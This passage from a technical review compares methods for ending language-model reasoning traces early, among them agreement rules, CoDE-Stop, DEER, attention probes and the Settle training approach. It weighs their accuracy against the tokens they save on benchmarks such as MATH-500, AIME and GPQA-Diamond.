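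The risk of stopping too early also grows with the length of the search, so it is highest for problems that need the most reasoning. Suppose a temporary answer has a 5 percent chance of completing a run of three at each checkpoint before the settling point. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of stopping too early is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Requiring a longer run reduces this risk, but each added checkpoint makes the model generate more tokens after its answer has settled.

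Agreement is more useful once the trace is complete. Lorup also used it to decide whether to check a finished answer against a second trace. If the final answer matched the last two forced answers, the program accepted it. Otherwise, the program drew a second trace and, if the two traces disagreed, drew a third and took the majority answer. On 2,310 problems, Concise-9B solved 1,979 this way, using about 11,100 tokens per problem. It solved 1,984 with at least two traces every time, using 16,600 tokens per problem, and 1,967 with a single trace, using 7,200.

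### Adding the model's confidence

Hosseini and colleagues' method, CoDE-Stop, also uses the model's confidence in each forced answer. It forces an answer whenever the model writes "Wait" and measures confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. It ends the trace if the confidence reaches a threshold, which rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two steps.

A second condition ends traces that seem to be getting nowhere. Step i counts as unstable if

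2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

The left side is the current confidence plus its latest change, which gives a straight-line forecast of the next value. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the forecast is 0.50 and the step is unstable. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the forecast is 0.80 and the step is stable.

CoDE-Stop gives each unstable step a weight of ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) + 1, where Tᵢ is the token count at that step and Tₖ is the current token count. An unstable step at token 1,000 starts with a weight of 1, which grows to about 3.1 by token 8,000. The method ends the trace when the sum of these weights reaches a limit, which the researchers scaled to the average trace length for each question set.

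This second condition stops traces that seem unlikely to succeed, whether or not their answers have settled. Qwen3-4B's correct AIME traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000, so stopping a trace that would have failed anyway saves many tokens with little loss of accuracy. Part of CoDE-Stop's saving is therefore not evidence that a program can recognize a settled answer.

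The table compares it with Liu and Wang's rule and with DEER, an earlier method that stops when confidence in a trial answer passes a fixed threshold. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of tokens, including those in the forced answers.

| Model and questions | Full trace | Agreement | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 94.0% (5,210) | 61.5% (1,656) | 93.7% (3,878) | 93.5% (3,696) |
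| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 69.1% (16,326) | 28.9% (9,073) | 68.1% (13,400) | 67.0% (12,837) |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 55.8% (9,536) | 39.1% (1,210) | 53.0% (6,496) | 52.4% (6,038) |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 95.3% (4,878) | 70.9% (1,588) | 94.8% (2,862) | 94.0% (2,723) |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME | 76.0% (15,137) | 41.9% (10,216) | 71.3% (11,295) | 68.3% (10,589) |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA-Diamond | 65.2% (8,447) | 44.7% (1,060) | 56.0% (3,799) | 54.2% (3,116) |

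Confidence is a better signal than agreement alone, and stopping on it saves many tokens on MATH-500 with little loss of accuracy. But for Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, CoDE-Stop's accuracy is 11 points below that of the full trace. DEER, which uses only the confidence threshold, lost 9 points, so the main cause is probably that the model was highly confident in answers it would later have corrected.

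The abstract reports a 25 to 50 percent reduction in total tokens. That range matches the average reduction in reasoning length on each question set, which doesn't count the forced answers. With the forced answers included, average token use across the four question sets fell by 19 to 43 percent, depending on the model.

### Stopping from a probe

A probe needs no forced answers while the model is writing. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's trace as soon as their attention probe gave one option a high enough probability, and took that option as the answer. This saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with a threshold of 95 percent, and 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond with a threshold of 80 percent. Both settings kept 97 percent of the original accuracy, so a model that scored 80 percent with full traces would score about 78. The paper's abstract instead reports savings of up to 80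 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, without stating the thresholds.

Much of the saving on MMLU-Redux probably comes from the many traces in which the probe's confidence was high from start to finish. To end those traces early, the probe has to detect that a question is easy, which is simpler than detecting that a hard one has just been resolved.

The lower threshold is also risky when the model changes its answer. In R1's Python trace, an 80 percent threshold would have returned the option that the model later rejected.

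Scalena and colleagues used their probe, which tells intermediate guesses from final ones, to decide when to stop a trace. Once the probe had classified a set number of sentences in a row as final guesses, they stopped the trace and made the model answer. On MATH-500, stopping at the first such sentence saved 39 percent of the tokens and kept 89 percent of the full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five in a row saved 26 percent and kept 98 percent. Full traces were right 80 percent of the time, so accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when stopping at the first sentence and about 2 when waiting for five.

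The probe did better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, which lowered accuracy to as little as 57 percent. A live program couldn't use that rule anyway, because a trace's length is unknown until the trace ends.

The same probe, trained only on MATH-500, saved 25 percent of tokens on AIME 2025 and 35 percent on GPQA-Diamond. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, it saved only 6 percent, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent. Confident intermediate guesses are common in those puzzles, and the probe may have mistaken some of them for final answers. Scalena and colleagues describe the losses outside MATH-500 as small, but an 11-point drop in accuracy is large for a 6 percent saving in tokens.

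In their abstract, Scalena and colleagues report savings of up to 55 percent with negligible effect on performance. That figure matches the largest median savings for Gemma and Qwen3-14B, but the table listing those savings has no accuracy figures. They also warn that cutting even a few traces too early may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical uses.

### Training the model to recognize the point

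A model normally ends its trace by writing the closing marker, so another approach is to train it to write that marker sooner. Brown and colleagues did this with Settle. They used the forced answers to label checkpoints in completed traces as settled or not, then trained the model to close its reasoning at the settled ones and continue at the others. The labels depend on what comes later in the trace, but the trained model has to decide from the text so far.

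If p is the probability of the closing marker at a checkpoint, and y is 1 where the answer has settled and 0 elsewhere, the loss that training reduces is

−[w·y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

The weight w sets how heavily the loss penalizes a missed chance to stop. In the main experiments it was 0.10, so the model learned to be cautious about stopping. If 90 percent of the checkpoints that look a certain way are settled, the loss is lowest when p = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10), or about 47 percent. If half are settled, the best p is only 9 percent.

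A second term penalizes changes to the model's predictions everywhere else in the trace, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Without this term, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.03 percent because the model repeated the closing marker or never gave a final answer.

Brown and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 traces from 50 mathematics problems. The table shows its results on other questions, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. A model that reached the limit still had to give an answer.

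| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 94.7% | 4,829 | 2,904 | 40% |
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 2,053 | 1,167 | 43% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 9,024 | 5,750 | 36% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 55.9% | 8,565 | 7,433 | 13% |
| AMC23 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 7,617 | 4,903 | 36% |
| Minerva | 48.2% | 44.5% | 6,536 | 3,327 | 49% |

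The savings carried over to other question sets more reliably than the accuracy did. On GPQA-Diamond, the model shortened its traces much less and lost no accuracy, unlike Qwen3-14B under CoDE-Stop. On Minerva, it halved the length of its traces and lost almost 4 points of accuracy.

Brown and colleagues also trained another copy of the model to reproduce the same traces cut at their settling points, but this worked less well than Settle. The copy wrote about 2,350 tokens per MATH-500 problem and was right 87.5 percent of the time. With w raised to 0.25, Settle wrote the same amount and was right 93.6 percent of the time. The copy had to learn every word of the shortened traces and saw only one stopping point in each, whereas Settle learned only when to stop and had many examples from each trace.

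The advantage over confidence-based stopping is smaller. DEER's best setting on MATH-500 reached 94.8 percent accuracy with 3,153 tokens, while Settle reached 94.4 percent with about 2,900, counting only answers the model gave without being forced. Settle was faster, though, because it doesn't stop to produce trial answers. With 32 problems running at once, 100 problems took 302 seconds with Settle, 324 with the original model and 521 with DEER. Settle's small speed gain over the original model shows that saving tokens doesn't always save much time.

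Brown and colleagues also measured directly how well the closing marker's probability separated checkpoints where the answer was correct and stayed correct from the rest. On 17,899 checkpoints from fixed Qwen3-4B traces, the AUC was 0.83 for Settle and 0.53 for the original model, which is barely better than guessing.

A long trace is more likely to have settled than a short one, and a correct answer is more likely to last than a wrong one, so a model could score well by judging only length and correctness. The strictest comparison therefore used only checkpoints with the same number of tokens and a currently correct answer. Settle's AUC fell to 0.70, with a 95 percent interval of 0.62 to 0.76, and the original model's was 0.50. Settle can partly predict which answers will last, but it is still often wrong.

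### Reasoning better or stopping sooner

A method that reduces the number of tokens without lowering accuracy may only have removed the end of the trace, without making the reasoning more efficient. Suppose a model settles on the right answer after 2,000 tokens and stops after 5,000. One trained version still settles after 2,000 tokens but stops after 3,000. Another settles after 1,000 tokens and also stops after 3,000. Both versions have the same accuracy and trace length, but only the second reaches the answer sooner than the original model. Forcing both to answer at 1,500 tokens would show the difference.

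Agreement rules, CoDE-Stop and probes leave the model's reasoning unchanged up to the cut, so they can stop the model sooner but can't make its answer settle sooner. Training, prompts and settings that change what the model writes could also change when its answer settles. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) examined prompts and settings by running a model twice on the same question and comparing the two runs after the same number of tokens.

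The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Carlon and colleagues compared each completed low- or medium-effort run with the high-effort run cut off at the same length. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate across two models and two sets of questions. But the cutoff comes where the lower-effort run ended, often partway through the high-effort run's reasoning, so the difference may not mean that the lower settings reason more efficiently.

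They therefore also compared the runs at a fixed 512 tokens and grouped the pairs by whether each run had finished. The lower-effort settings were 2.8 to 19.0 points more accurate overall. In every comparison, the largest contribution came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished, which added 3.4 to 15.8 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished added −1.0 to 3.2 points, and the two settings never clearly differed in accuracy on these pairs. Lower effort gave better early answers mostly because it finished sooner. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

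When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and give priority to an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.7 to 63.5 percent. Some of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the share of runs that had already finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2 to 31.9 percent. But accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs of runs in which neither had finished (95 percent interval 0.6 to 5.0), so the instruction seems to have improved the early reasoning a little too. There was no clear gain at 2,048 tokens. Another prompt, which announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning, shortened the traces by 12 to 17 percent but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same length.

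Final accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model is in its wrong answers. In 21 to 36 percent of the completed lower-effort runs, gpt-oss gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2 to 11.7 percent of the high-effort runs cut off at the same length. Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting the probability given to the correct answer separately, along with how many runs finish correctly by a deadline, how accurate the answers are when the model has to stop, and how runs compare while both are unfinished.

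Accuracy and token counts alone can't show whether the model reasons better with Settle. The penalty on other changes makes it more likely that the model mainly learned when to stop. Finishing sooner can also raise a score by itself. When only unforced answers counted, Settle raised MATH-500 accuracy from 93.9 to 94.4 percent, but accuracy fell by half a point when unfinished runs were also forced to answer.

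Lorup compared Concise-9B with the original model at matched lengths on 1,276 hard problems. At the point where Concise-9B finished each problem, its answer was correct on 930, while the original model's forced answer was correct on 866. Part of this lead of 64 arises because a finished answer tends to beat a forced one, even between two runs of the same model. Three more sets of runs by the original model, scored at their own stopping points, got 9, 17 and 32 more problems right than the same 866. Subtracting the average of these differences leaves Concise-9B about 45 problems ahead, with a 95 percent interval of 17 to 73. Most of its token saving came from stopping sooner after the answer had settled, but it also reached some answers earlier than the original model.
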